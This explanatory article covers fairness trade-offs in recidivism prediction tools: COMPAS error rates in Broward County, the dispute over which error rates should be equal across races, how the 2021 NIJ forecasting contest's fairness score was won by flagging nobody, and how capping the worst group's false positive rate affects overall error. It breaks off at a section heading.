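# Capping the worst group's false positive rate in recidivism prediction: the trade-off with overall error

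## Predicting reoffending and the two ways to be wrong

A recidivism prediction tool estimates how likely a person in the criminal justice system is to reoffend. No official record captures every offence, so developers and researchers measure reoffending by a recorded event, usually a new arrest or charge within two years. The tools are common in the United States. *Risk Assessment Landscape*, an overview from the Department of Justice's Bureau of Justice Assistance, lists pretrial decisions, prison, jail, release, parole and probation among the points where agencies use them. Part of their appeal is that a low score can keep someone out of prison. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, reports that Virginia judges who used a tool in sentencing nonviolent offenders sent nearly half of them to alternatives to prison in 2014.

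RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, is a fairly typical example. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), the tool uses 43 facts about an inmate. Twenty of them cannot change, such as the age at which the person's criminal activity began, and 23 can, such as level of education. A logistic regression produces a score by giving each fact a weight and turning the weighted sum into a probability. Thresholds on the score sort inmates into low, medium and high risk. Prison staff use the risk level in their evaluation, which judges consider when they rule on parole or the conditions of a sentence. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes this kind of assessment as a high-risk use of AI.

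Researchers studying a tool's errors usually reduce its risk levels to one threshold. The tool flags everyone who scores above the threshold, meaning it predicts they will reoffend. A judge or parole board still has to decide what to do about a flagged person. Someone also has to choose the threshold. Lowering it flags more people who would have reoffended and more who would not.

### Four outcomes and one identity

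Most of what researchers know about these mistakes comes from a tool called COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe (now equivant). It gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions, which they answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The survey *National Tools* finds a rival tool, the PSA, in pretrial use in five states and 59 counties, with 56.3 million people, and COMPAS in only 11 counties, with 4.3 million. COMPAS is prominent because ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, matched them to later criminal records and published the data. Researchers have since found errors in that data.

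ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports results for 7,214 people followed for two years. It treats a medium or high score as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 2,681 (true negatives) | 1,282 (false positives) |
| Reoffended | 1,216 (false negatives) | 2,035 (true positives) |

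Two cases from the same county illustrate these errors. Brisha Borden, 18, who had tried to ride off on a child's bicycle and scooter, was a false positive. COMPAS gave her an 8, but she was not charged with a new crime in the next two years. Vernon Prater, 41, who had shoplifted tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, was a false negative. COMPAS gave him a 3, but he later broke into a warehouse and received an eight-year sentence.

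The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool flagged, here 1,282 of 3,963, or 32 percent. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who did reoffend whom the tool failed to flag, here 1,216 of 3,251, or 37 percent. The FPR is easily confused with the share of flagged people who did not reoffend, which is 1,282 of 3,317, or 39 percent. The other 61 percent of flagged people did reoffend, and this share is called the positive predictive value (PPV). ProPublica's statement that COMPAS predicts recidivism correctly 61 percent of the time refers to the PPV, not to accuracy over everyone scored.

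Two more quantities complete the set. The base rate is the share of people who reoffend, here 45 percent. The population error is the share of all people whose prediction was wrong, whichever way it was wrong: 2,498 out of 7,214, or 35 percent. A false negative can only happen to someone who reoffends and a false positive only to someone who does not, so the population error is an average of the two rates, weighted by how common each kind of person is:

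population error = base rate × FNR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

With the Broward figures, the identity gives 0.451 × 0.374 + 0.549 × 0.323 = 0.346, which matches the population error. It also shows how the two kinds of mistake trade off. In Broward, cutting the false positive rate by one percentage point lowers the population error by about 0.55 points if nothing else changes. If the same cut raises the false negative rate by more than about 1.2 points, the population error rises.

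### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's main finding came from splitting the table by race. The rows below follow from its published counts; "all" includes people of other races.

| | People | Base rate | FPR | FNR | PPV | Population error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,214 | 45% | 32% | 37% | 61% | 35% |
| Black defendants | 3,696 | 51% | 45% | 28% | 63% | 36% |
| White defendants | 2,454 | 39% | 23% | 48% | 59% | 33% |

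COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants nearly equally often, but it made different kinds of mistakes. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged as likely to reoffend, while among those who did, white defendants were much more likely not to have been flagged. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black defendants, although the COMPAS questionnaire does not include race.

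Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica*, based on its own analysis of the same data, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The defence rested on the column headed PPV. About six in ten flagged people reoffended, whether they were Black or white, so a flag meant nearly the same thing for both groups. Both sides had their numbers right but disagreed about which number should be equal across the groups.

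No imperfect tool could have satisfied both. For example, consider a tool that catches 60 percent of those who will reoffend, and whose flags are right 60 percent of the time, in two groups of 1,000 people. In a group with a base rate of 51 percent, it catches 306 of the 510 reoffenders and wrongly flags 204 of the 490 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 42 percent. In a group with a base rate of 39 percent, it wrongly flags 156 of the 610 people who do not reoffend, a rate of 26 percent. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, states the general relation: FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR), where FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, PPV is the predictive value (the share of flags that are right), and FNR is the false negative rate (the share of reoffenders the tool misses). If two groups have the same predictive value but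 different base rates, at least one of the two error rates must differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores that express probabilities, with only two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates.

A gap like the one in Broward is therefore not by itself evidence that the tool was badly built, and critics dispute how much a group's false positive rate can reveal about fairness at all. But the gap can still harm people in the group with the higher rate, and there is still a choice about which quantity to control.

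### Why single out false positives

The usual reason for focusing on false positives is the harm they can do to the person flagged. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) notes that one may consider a false positive more harmful to an individual than a false negative because it can lead to mistaken incarceration. A Wisconsin case reported by ProPublica shows how a score can affect a sentence. Paul Zilly was convicted of stealing tools and a lawnmower, and the two sides had agreed on a plea deal after the prosecutor proposed one year in the county jail. The judge, who had seen that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for future violence, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. After an appeal, he cut the sentence to 18 months, which he said was probably what he would have given without the score. By the judge's account, the score had added about six months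 to the original sentence, though the case does not show whether the rating was mistaken.

In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson tried to measure the harm of jail by asking people to imagine both being jailed and being the victim of a crime, and to compare the two. The median respondent rated a day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and class, and among people who had been in jail or had been victims of crime. Stevenson and Mayson also cite a validation study of COMPAS in which even the highest risk group had only a 2.5 percent chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. At that rate, the state would have to jail forty of these people for a month each to prevent roughly one such offence. By the median respondent's rating, this would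 do as much harm as forty aggravated assaults.

Chouldechova cites estimates that support the opposing view, putting the cost of a missed reoffender at 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false flag. Anyone who accepts those figures will want a low threshold and tolerate many false positives. Stevenson and Mayson make a somewhat different comparison, weighing the harm to the person jailed against the harm to the victim and deliberately setting aside indirect and fiscal costs. The harm of a false flag also depends on how the flag is used. Some federal probation offices use their score to decide who gets more support, and a false flag there harms the person much less than it would at a bail hearing. The case for guarding against false positives is therefore a judgement about harm, and it is strongest where a flag leads to jail and the person flagged has not been convicted of anything.

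### Equal rates, or a limit on the worst one

Someone who accepts that judgement could require either that the false positive rate be the same in every group or that no group's rate exceed a ceiling, γ. The second requirement allows rates to differ between groups, provided none is above γ.

Requiring equal false positive rates, the more familiar demand, doesn't guarantee that the worse-off group's rate will fall, though supporters usually hope it will. In Broward, the rates were 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. A county with those rates could comply by wrongly flagging more white defendants until their rate also reached 45 percent, which would leave no Black defendant better off. Lowering the higher rate is possible but can mean missing many more reoffenders. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS flags had to be right equally often in both groups, lowering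 Black defendants' false positive rate to that of white defendants would mean missing around 70 percent of Black reoffenders, compared with the 28 percent COMPAS actually missed.

Diana and colleagues argue for focusing on the worst-off group instead of equalising error rates. They start with a minimax model, which makes the highest group error rate as small as possible. If another model from the same class gives all groups an equal error rate, that rate therefore cannot be lower than the minimax model's highest. Every group does at least as well under minimax as under equality, and some may do better. On the Broward data, with groups defined by race and by sex and total error as the measure, the minimax model's worst group had an error rate of about 32.5 percent, and other groups had rates as low as 29.5 percent. The equalised model gave every group, including the worst-off, a higher error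 rate of between 38 and 39 percent.

That comparison concerns total error, but a ceiling on false positive rates likewise never rewards making a tool treat the better-off group worse. However, it does not directly control the gap between groups. Under a ceiling of 20 percent, a tool may wrongly flag 20 percent of the non-reoffenders in one group and 5 percent in another. Someone who regards the disparity itself as the injustice can reasonably object. Chouldechova shows that when flagged people receive a fixed, harsher penalty, the difference in average penalty between two groups of non-reoffenders equals the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the penalties. A ceiling does limit this gap indirectly, because two rates between zero and γ cannot differ by more than γ.

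The same change can be an improvement by one standard and a setback by the other. ProPublica repeated its analysis with a stricter threshold, counting only high scores as flags. The false positive rate fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. The ratio between the two rates grew from about two to one to about three to one, but the rate for Black defendants, the worst-off group, dropped by almost two thirds.

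Under the stricter threshold, people with medium scores who went on to reoffend now counted as misses. Any ceiling on false positives raises the same problem. Diana and colleagues ask how much the overall error in these data must rise as the highest false positive rate allowed in any group is lowered, and where to stop lowering it.

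## Why a false positive rate of zero is free, and a contest that rewarded it

An agency that flags nobody as likely to reoffend has a false positive rate of zero for every group, so it can meet any cap on that rate without looking at data. A low false positive rate therefore doesn't show, on its own, that a forecast is good. In 2021 a US government research agency ran a forecasting contest with a fairness score that did not account for this, and some of the prizes went to teams whose forecasts flagged no one.

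### The rule that flags nobody

A rule that predicts "will not reoffend" for everyone wrongly flags no one, so its false positive rate is zero in every group. The minimax false positive rate, the lowest that any rule can achieve for the worst group, is therefore zero for every dataset and every way of dividing people into groups. It gives no information about the people, the records or the quality of the tool. Diana and colleagues point this out in a footnote, and add that a rule that flags everyone has a false negative rate of zero.

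Both are constant classifiers, rules that give everyone the same prediction whatever their record. Flagging nobody has an obvious price, which is that it misses every person who goes on to reoffend. Its false negative rate is 1 in every group, and the identity for population error becomes

population error = base rate × 1 + (1 − base rate) × 0 = base rate

In Broward County, flagging nobody would have produced an error rate of 45 percent, against 35 percent for COMPAS. It would have spared the 1,282 people whom COMPAS wrongly flagged but missed the 2,035 reoffenders whom COMPAS correctly flagged, for 753 more mistakes in total.

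The constant rule also passes several well-known fairness tests exactly. Every group has a false positive rate of 0 and a false negative rate of 1, and the rule flags the same share of each group, namely none. Even the conflict between ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's disappears. The share of flags that turn out right is zero divided by zero in every group, and with no flags, a flag can't mean different things for different groups.

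Flagging people at random does almost as well on these tests. Suppose a rule ignores the record and flags each person with probability q. In every group, it flags a share q of those who would not have reoffended and misses a share 1 − q of those who would. A random rule can therefore equalize error rates across groups at any false positive rate, but its two error rates always add up to 1. For COMPAS in Broward the sum was about 0.70, and the distance below 1 is a rough measure of how well the tool distinguished people who would reoffend from those who would not.

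Based on ProPublica's counts, the table below compares COMPAS with two rules that use no information about the defendant. The groups are Black and white defendants, and population error covers everyone.

| | Flag nobody | Coin flip | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest group FPR | 0% | 50% | 45% |
| Gap between the groups' FPRs | 0 | 0 | over 20 points |
| Population error | 45% | 50% | 35% |
| Highest group error | 51% | 50% | 36% |
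| Highest of all group FPRs and FNRs | 100% | 50% | 48% |

On the first two rows the rule that flags nobody is unbeatable. On the other three it loses to COMPAS, by a wide margin.

### Why total error is different

*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) introduced the idea of judging a classifier by its worst-off group. It applied the idea to each group's risk rather than its false positive rate. Risk is the average loss over everyone in the group, so it counts both false positives and false negatives. The method first discards any classifier that another could improve on for one group without harming the rest. From those that remain, it chooses the one whose worst-off group has the lowest risk.

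When the measure is total error, a rule that flags nobody has an error in each group equal to that group's base rate. Its worst error is therefore the highest base rate, which in Broward is the 51 percent of Black defendants who reoffended. A coin flip has an error of 50 percent in every group, and getting below that takes information about who is likely to reoffend. The 32.5 percent that the minimax model of Diana and colleagues reached for its worst group therefore reflects the data and the model, whereas a rule can reach a minimax false positive rate of zero without using any data.

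Total error is a weaker safeguard when reoffending is rare, though. If 5 percent of the highest-risk group reoffend, flagging nobody misclassifies at most 5 percent of any group, which may be hard for a tool to beat. This mattered a great deal in the 2021 contest, whose data had a base rate well below Broward's.

### The 2021 forecasting contest

The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research arm of the US Department of Justice, opened its Recidivism Forecasting Challenge in April 2021 with $723,000 in prize money. More than 70 teams took part. The data covered over 25,000 people whom the state of Georgia released from prison to parole between 2013 and 2015. NIJ gave teams the records and outcomes of 18,028 of these people and withheld the outcomes of the other 7,807. The teams had to forecast the probability that each person in the second group would have a new arrest for a felony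 or misdemeanour. Each of the three rounds covered one of the first three years on parole, and after each round NIJ removed the people who had reoffended.

NIJ measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a new arrest and 0 for no arrest. For a forecast of 0.3, the squared difference is 0.49 if the person is arrested again and 0.09 if not. Lower scores are better, and giving everyone a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25. Unlike population error, the Brier score is calculated directly from the probabilities and needs no threshold.

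A second set of prizes went to forecasts that were both accurate and racially fair, with men and women scored separately. For these, NIJ used the formula

score = (1 − Brier score) × (1 − |FPR for Black parolees − FPR for white parolees|)

where the highest score wins. A false positive rate needs yes/no predictions, so NIJ counted any forecast of 0.5 or more as a flag.

NIJ had a sensible reason for choosing false positives. White, Applegarth and colleagues (2022) explain in *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* that someone wrongly labeled high risk may face excessive supervision, which research has linked to worse outcomes for the people supervised. Such errors also take supervision away from those who might benefit from it. White and colleagues acknowledge that NIJ could have used false negatives instead, or both.

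The formula has no term for missed reoffenders, however. A set of forecasts that flags nobody has a false positive rate of zero for both races, so the second factor equals 1, its maximum. The first factor does not prevent this, because it depends on the probabilities themselves, not on whether any of them reaches 0.5. An entrant could build the most accurate model possible, then change every forecast of 0.5 or more to 0.4999. NIJ rounded forecasts to four decimal places, so 0.4999 was the highest value that did not count as a flag.

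### Why the trick cost so little

Lowering those forecasts makes them less accurate, and it is worth working out by how much. If a person's true chance of reoffending is p and the forecast is f, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part is unavoidable, and the second comes from forecasting something other than the true chance. For someone with a true chance of 0.6, an honest forecast has an expected error of 0.24 and a forecast of 0.4999 has an expected error of 0.25, so clipping adds 0.01. If one parolee in ten were like this, the Brier score for the whole group would rise by only 0.001.

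The fairness penalty it avoided was usually much larger. Among first-year entries for women that received a penalty, the average gap in false positive rates was 0.0163. The most accurate forecasts for women in that round had a Brier score of 0.1719, which gives a fairness score of 0.828 with no penalty and about 0.815 with an average one. First and fourth place for accuracy, in different size categories, were about 0.002 apart, so a team that flagged people was unlikely to win a fairness prize.

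All of this depended on the cutoff of 0.5. About 30 percent of the parolees reoffended in the first year (21 percent of the women and 31 percent of the men in the training data), so not many people had a forecast above 0.5. White and colleagues compared the winning entries with NIJ's benchmarks, simple models that forecast the average reoffending rate of a person's demographic group. The highest first-year rate among the 28 combinations of sex, race and age was 43 percent, for Black men aged 18 to 22. The simple models therefore flagged no one and received no penalty, so White and colleagues left them out of the fairness comparison.

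The best of these models for first-year forecasts of women had a Brier score of 0.190, which corresponds to a fairness score of 0.810. So a lookup table of sex, race and age, which assigns different risks to Black and white people of the same sex and age, would have scored within 0.005 of the most accurate model with an average penalty.

### The teams that flagged no one

Mohler and Porter (2021), who had entered the contest, tested the trick in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score in the NIJ recidivism forecasting challenge*. They used the 18,028 parolees with known outcomes, of whom 5,377 had reoffended within a year, training their models on 9,000 and testing them on the rest. Some models ignored fairness, including linear regression, logistic regression and the more flexible gradient boosting. Others tried to narrow the racial gap, such as by giving both races equal weight in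 training, adding a penalty for differences in the average score of non-reoffenders, or lowering the scores of Black parolees above the cutoff. The crudest method lowered every score of 0.5 or more to 0.4999.

The models were almost equally accurate, each with a mean squared error (the Brier score) of 0.192 or 0.193. Their fairness scores ran from 0.787 to 0.808, and simple truncation did as well as or better than the more sophisticated methods. The highest score is about what the formula gives for an error of 0.192 with no penalty. The lowest implies a gap in false positive rates of roughly 2.5 percentage points, so even the worst model's gap was not far from zero.

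Mohler and Porter also tried other cutoffs. As the cutoff moved further from the base rate of 0.30, the methods designed for fairness and the ordinary regressions became harder to tell apart because fewer people scored above it. At 0.5, a model trained for accuracy alone had a nearly optimal fairness score. Mohler and Porter call the truncated solution trivial and of no practical use, since an agency needs some scores above the cutoff to find the people who most need support or other intervention.

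Their own team, PASDA, still truncated its forecasts for women, though not for men. It placed first, third and second in the three rounds of the fairness category for women, but never reached the top five in the category for men. These results are what one would expect if truncation explained much of the team's success in the women's category, but they are not a controlled experiment, because forecasting for men and forecasting for women are different problems.

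A second team, MCHawks, consisted of the criminologists Giovanni Circo and Andrew Wheeler. Wheeler, in *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge*, says they first tried to build the fairness requirement into the training of a logistic regression, but in practice this only added noise, so they clipped all their probabilities to below 0.5. He reports that the team did much better in the fairness categories in the first two rounds. He thinks they lost an accuracy prize in the first round because of the clipping, as teams could submit only one set of forecasts for both kinds of prize. They still won first place for overall accuracy in the second round. Wheeler (2022), in *New paper*, concludes that with fairness constraints "you sometimes have to be careful what you wish for", and the abstract of Circo and Wheeler (2022), *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model*,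 calls their solution to balancing false positive rates "trivial".

Other teams probably flagged nobody too. White and colleagues report five fairness winners for each sex in each round, 30 in all. Fifteen had no penalty, and the other 15 had penalties below half a percentage point. A penalty of exactly zero is hard to get except by flagging nobody, because two groups of different sizes will rarely have the same rate by chance. Eleven of the zero-penalty winners were among those for women and four among those for men. This is consistent with clipping reducing accuracy more for men, who had higher forecasts. Some of these teams may have flagged no one unintentionally.

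### What the fairness score could not show

Clipping preserved the ranking of parolees, except among those whom the team had moved to 0.4999, who were now tied at the top. A parolee with a forecast of 0.45 still ranked above one with 0.20. A parole office could have used the clipped forecasts to decide whom to see first, but the yes/no prediction was now the same for everyone.

That is also why a perfect fairness score offered so little protection. NIJ had measured fairness at a threshold where hardly anyone was flagged, and an agency would have had to use a different threshold. An office that used the same forecasts with a cutoff of 0.3, or gave extra supervision to the riskiest fifth, would have flagged some people wrongly. The score did not limit how unevenly those mistakes fell on Black and white parolees.

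The National Institute of Justice (NIJ) chose the winners by a formula that included the penalty, so small penalties among them were to be expected whatever the link between accuracy and fairness. The easiest way to get a small penalty was to flag no one. The official accounts mostly miss this. An NIJ article takes the winners' small penalties to suggest that as models became more accurate, they also became fairer. White and colleagues suggest that the winning entries predicted women's recidivism more fairly, although they add that the likely cause is women's lower rate of reoffending combined with a common cutoff of 0.5.

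The sharpest criticism came from Jegede, Gerchick and colleagues (2023), staff of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its New York affiliate. In *Challenge Accepted?*, they object that NIJ did not justify the cutoff of 0.5, when developers normally choose a threshold by experimenting with the data. They count six winning papers that had pointed out the problem. One of these found "almost never any false positives for either black or white parolees", and Jegede and colleagues argue that the lack of false positives led contestants to report no racial disparities in data where disparities were likely. They think NIJ would have caught the mistake if it had let participants comment on the rules during the contest, which seems plausible given how many noticed it.

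A team from the software company SAS also questioned the accuracy results. It found that some variables, such as those on drug tests and employment, seemed to reflect a person's situation when Georgia compiled the data, years after release, and so could reveal whether the person had been arrested. The team concluded that any leading model would owe its success to this leak. NIJ supplied those variables for the test group only from the second round on, so the first-year figures above are less exposed to the problem.

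Another of their examples shows why accuracy should be compared with that of a rule that makes the same prediction for everyone. A paper that won $15,000 cited a neural network's 67 percent accuracy as evidence of deep learning's potential. Flagging nobody would have been right about nearly 69 percent of the men and 78 percent of the women in the first round's test group, and about higher percentages of both in later rounds. If the 67 percent refers to one of the contest's yearly outcomes, the neural network was less accurate than flagging nobody.

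In NIJ's January 2025 report, *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports*, White, Rief and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 25 reports by winners other than students. They call it a mistake that NIJ did not require winners to discuss fairness and bias, and they acknowledge that the contest defined fairness narrowly. They also say that the winning scores often differed only at the fifth or sixth decimal place, too little to matter in practice. But with margins that small, even a tiny fairness penalty could decide a prize. They leave analysis of the fairness scores to a future publication. They say that building fairness into a model can give fairer results "with minimal compromises to accuracy", though they call for further investigation. The contest is poor evidence for that claim. Clipping reduced accuracy only slightly because it changed few forecasts, so the result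 doesn't show how much accuracy a tool that does flag people would lose if it were made fairer.

### Four repairs

Wheeler objects to the multiplication as well as the cutoff, and suggests adding λ times the difference in false positives to the Brier score, where λ sets how much fairness counts. This makes the trade-off easier to control, but forecasts that flag nobody still have a difference of zero and so receive no penalty at any λ. Raising λ therefore makes clipping more attractive. Moving the cutoff to 0.3 would have helped more, because a team would have had to lower many more forecasts, and by larger amounts. For someone whose true chance of recidivism is 0.5, clipping the forecast adds nothing to the expected Brier score at a cutoff of 0.5 and adds 0.04 at a cutoff of 0.3.

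A sturdier approach is to change the problem so that flagging nobody has a cost. There are at least four ways to do it.

Diana and colleagues keep the ceiling γ on the false positive rate, but minimise population error rather than the false positive rate itself. The constant rule is still allowed, even at γ = 0, so the problem always has a solution. But its population error equals the base rate, so any permitted rule with a lower error is preferred. Diana and colleagues argue that relaxing a minimax requirement in this way is useful in practice because a small increase in γ can sometimes greatly reduce overall error.

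This repair works better in some places than in others. When both kinds of mistake count equally, flagging a group of people lowers the population error only if more than half of them would reoffend. Many defendants in Broward, where the base rate was 45 percent, met that condition. Few first-year parolees in Georgia did, and Mohler and Porter found that every method they tried there had a low false positive rate at a cutoff of 0.5. A cap of 10 percent might not have constrained a developer in Georgia who wanted accuracy, and the best rule under it might still have flagged very few people.

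One alternative is to minimise the highest error rate in any group, counting both false positive and false negative rates. Flagging nobody then scores 1, the worst possible result, and so does flagging everyone. A rule that flags people at random with probability q scores q or 1 − q, whichever is larger, so its best score is 0.5, from a coin flip, and scoring lower requires predictive information.

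Martinez and colleagues did something close to this with hospital data. They predicted which intensive care patients would die and divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether they died. Accuracy among patients who survived is 1 minus the false positive rate, and accuracy among those who died is 1 minus the false negative rate, so protecting the worst of the eight groups guards against both kinds of mistake. An ordinarily trained model was right about 89.5 percent of patients overall but only 19 percent in its worst group. The minimax model raised accuracy in the worst group to 72.6 percent, while overall accuracy fell to 76.2 percent.

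That fall of 13 points shows the kind of loss this repair can cause. The repair can also score a model harshly. COMPAS scores 0.48 in Broward because it missed 48 percent of white reoffenders. That barely beats a coin, although COMPAS's population error was 15 points lower than the coin's. Using one threshold for everybody left little room to improve, since a lower threshold would have caught more white reoffenders but pushed the false positive rate for Black defendants up from 45 percent. The repair also drops the original judgement that a false positive is worse than a false negative. It treats a 40 percent rate of either as equally bad, and someone who singled out false positives because they can put people in jail may not agree.

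**Fix the number of people flagged.** If a programme has 200 places and must fill them, flagging nobody is no longer an option. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, study problems of this kind. They prove that with a fixed number of places, minimising any standard measure of prediction error amounts to maximising the number of true positives. For population error the reason is simple. Suppose a tool flags k people, R people reoffend and the tool correctly flags TP of them. It then makes k − TP false positives and R − TP false negatives, so

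number of errors = k + R − 2 × TP

Because the number of people flagged (k) and the number who reoffend (R) are fixed, the number of errors depends only on the number of true positives (TP). Suppose 300 of 1,000 parolees will reoffend and 200 must be flagged. Flagging at random would on average catch 60 reoffenders and make 380 errors. A tool that correctly flags 120 makes 260 errors. Flagging nobody, if the rules allowed it, would make 300 errors, so half of a tool's flags must be correct to match that.

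The minimum false positive rate is no longer zero either. The lottery wrongly flags 140 of the 700 people who would not have reoffended, or 20 percent, and this rate is the same in every group on average. The better tool wrongly flags 80, or 11 percent. It now makes sense to ask for the lowest possible false positive rate in the worst-off group, and the answer depends on how well the tool predicts reoffending.

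Bachmat and Livni Navon themselves think of a place as a benefit, like a doctor's appointment or a seat in a programme for gifted children. They protect the worst-off group through max-min fairness, which maximises the number of true positives per head in the group that has the fewest. They show that this can sacrifice many true positives overall when a tool's predictions are much less informative for one group than for another. Finding as many true positives in the group with less informative predictions requires giving it more of the places, and in extreme cases nearly all the places go to people who did not need them. The loss compared with the best unconstrained allocation has no upper limit. A milder criterion, proportional fairness, which trades the groups' gains off against each other, keeps at least half of the true positives when there are two groups of equal size and the tool's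 probabilities are accurate.

Their criterion fits a flag that brings someone help, such as a place in a job programme. It fits poorly when the flag leads to detention, where the people with most to lose are those flagged wrongly. Fixing the number of people flagged also makes sense only if that number is fixed in practice. Requiring a court to detain 200 people regardless of how dangerous they were would rule out the empty solution of flagging no one, but it would create a worse problem.

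The last repair assigns a harm to each false flag and each missed reoffender and minimises the total. Among 100 first-year parolees in Georgia, about 30 would reoffend. At the low end of the estimates that Chouldechova cites, a miss does 2.6 times as much harm as a false flag. Missing all 30 then does as much harm as 78 false flags, while flagging everyone produces only 70, so flagging everyone is the better of the two constant rules. If a false flag does more harm than a miss, flagging nobody is better than flagging everyone, and if the difference is large enough, it is the best policy overall. Whoever chooses it on those grounds has weighed the missed reoffenders and accepted them, whereas the contest's fairness formula left them out.

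## The lowest error possible under a cap

Diana and colleagues define the capped problem as finding the rule with the lowest population error among all rules whose false positive rate is at most γ in every group. With real data, a developer has to search for that rule within some family of models. The problem is much simpler for a hypothetical developer who knows the true chance that a person with a given record will reoffend, and who may also use the person's group. No tool that uses the same information can make fewer errors under the same cap than this developer's solution.

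An invented population shows how the solution works. It has 1,000 people in two groups, spread over four levels of risk.

| Risk of reoffending | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 150 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 200 |
| All | 600 | 400 |
| Will reoffend | 300 | 148 |
| Will not reoffend | 300 | 252 |

Of the 150 people in group A with a risk of 0.8, for example, 120 will reoffend and 30 will not. These are averages, so some of the counts below include fractions of a person.

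### The best rule without a cap

Since both kinds of mistake count equally, flagging someone lowers the population error only if their risk, p, is above 0.5. The best rule without a cap therefore flags everyone above that level. At exactly 0.5, either prediction is equally good (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024, *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*).

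In the example, this rule flags everyone at 0.8 and 0.6. It makes 90 false positives and 90 false negatives in group A, and 32 false positives and 80 false negatives in group B. These 292 mistakes among 1,000 people give a population error of 0.292. The false positive rate is 90/300 = 0.30 in group A and 32/252 = 0.127 in group B.

So group A's rate is more than twice as high, even though everyone faces the same threshold, because a larger share of the people in group A who will not reoffend have risky-looking records. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, found the same pattern in Broward County after estimating defendants' risk of violent reoffending from everything in the data except race. A single threshold that detained 30 percent of defendants would have detained 32 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend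 violently and 14 percent of the white ones.

### Riskiest people first

Now suppose γ is 0.10. Group A has 300 people who will not reoffend, so the rule may wrongly flag up to 30 of them. Group B has 252, so its limit is 25.2. Flags in one group don't reduce the other group's limit, and the total number of mistakes is the sum of the two groups' mistakes. The developer can therefore minimize mistakes within each group's limit separately.

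Within a group, the developer has to decide whom to flag first. Flagging a person at 0.8 uses up 0.2 of a false positive on average and avoids 0.8 of a false negative, for a net saving of 0.6 mistakes. That is a saving of 3 mistakes per false positive. A flag at 0.6 uses up 0.4 of a false positive and saves 0.2 mistakes, or only half a mistake per false positive. At 0.4, a flag causes more mistakes than it avoids. In general,

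mistakes saved per false positive = (2p − 1)/(1 − p)

which rises with p. The best rule therefore starts with the riskiest people and works down until it has used up the allowance or reached a risk of 0.5.

This is a version of a result that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 for statistical tests. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) restates their lemma. Among tests that wrongly reject a true hypothesis at no more than a fixed rate, the most powerful one rejects when the likelihood ratio passes a cutoff. The likelihood ratio measures how much more common a record is among people who reoffend than among people who do not. It equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − b)/b, where p is the person's risk of reoffending and b is the group's base rate. Since b is the same for everyone in a group, likelihood ratio and risk rank its members in the same order. *Imbalanced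 classification* (2020) accordingly writes the best rule as a threshold on the probability.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, recommend capping one type of error when it is hard to justify a specific weight for each type, as in lending. They argue that policy can more easily guide the choice of a cap. However, their cap applies to the whole population, and they protect groups by separately limiting the gap between them.

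Corbett-Davies and colleagues use a swapping argument to prove that threshold rules are best. Suppose a rule for group A flags 10 people with a risk of 0.6 but leaves 20 people with a risk of 0.8 unflagged. Unflagging the 10 removes 4 false positives and 6 correct flags. Flagging the 20 adds 4 false positives and 16 correct flags. The group's false positive rate stays the same, and the rule makes 10 fewer mistakes. Any rule that flags some people while leaving riskier people in the same group unflagged allows a swap like this. They used the argument for rules that must have equal false positive rates across groups, but it also works for a cap because the swap does not change any group's rate.

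Each group's threshold is therefore the higher of two numbers:

threshold for group g = max(0.5, t_g(γ))

where t_g(γ) is the threshold that would bring the group's false positive rate to exactly γ. At a cap of 0.20, for instance, group A needs a threshold above 0.5, while group B keeps the threshold it would have had anyway.

Under a cap, no group's threshold falls below 0.5, but requiring equal false positive rates can push one below it. Zeng and colleagues derive formulas for limiting the gap between two groups' false positive rates, which raise one group's threshold above 0.5 and lower the other's below it. In the example, the most accurate rule with equal rates leaves group A's rate at 0.30 and raises group B's to 0.30 by flagging about 73 people whose risk is only 0.4. This increases population error from 0.292 to 0.307. A cap of 0.20 gives the same error, but it cuts group A's rate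 by a third and leaves group B's at 0.127.

### Drawing the curve

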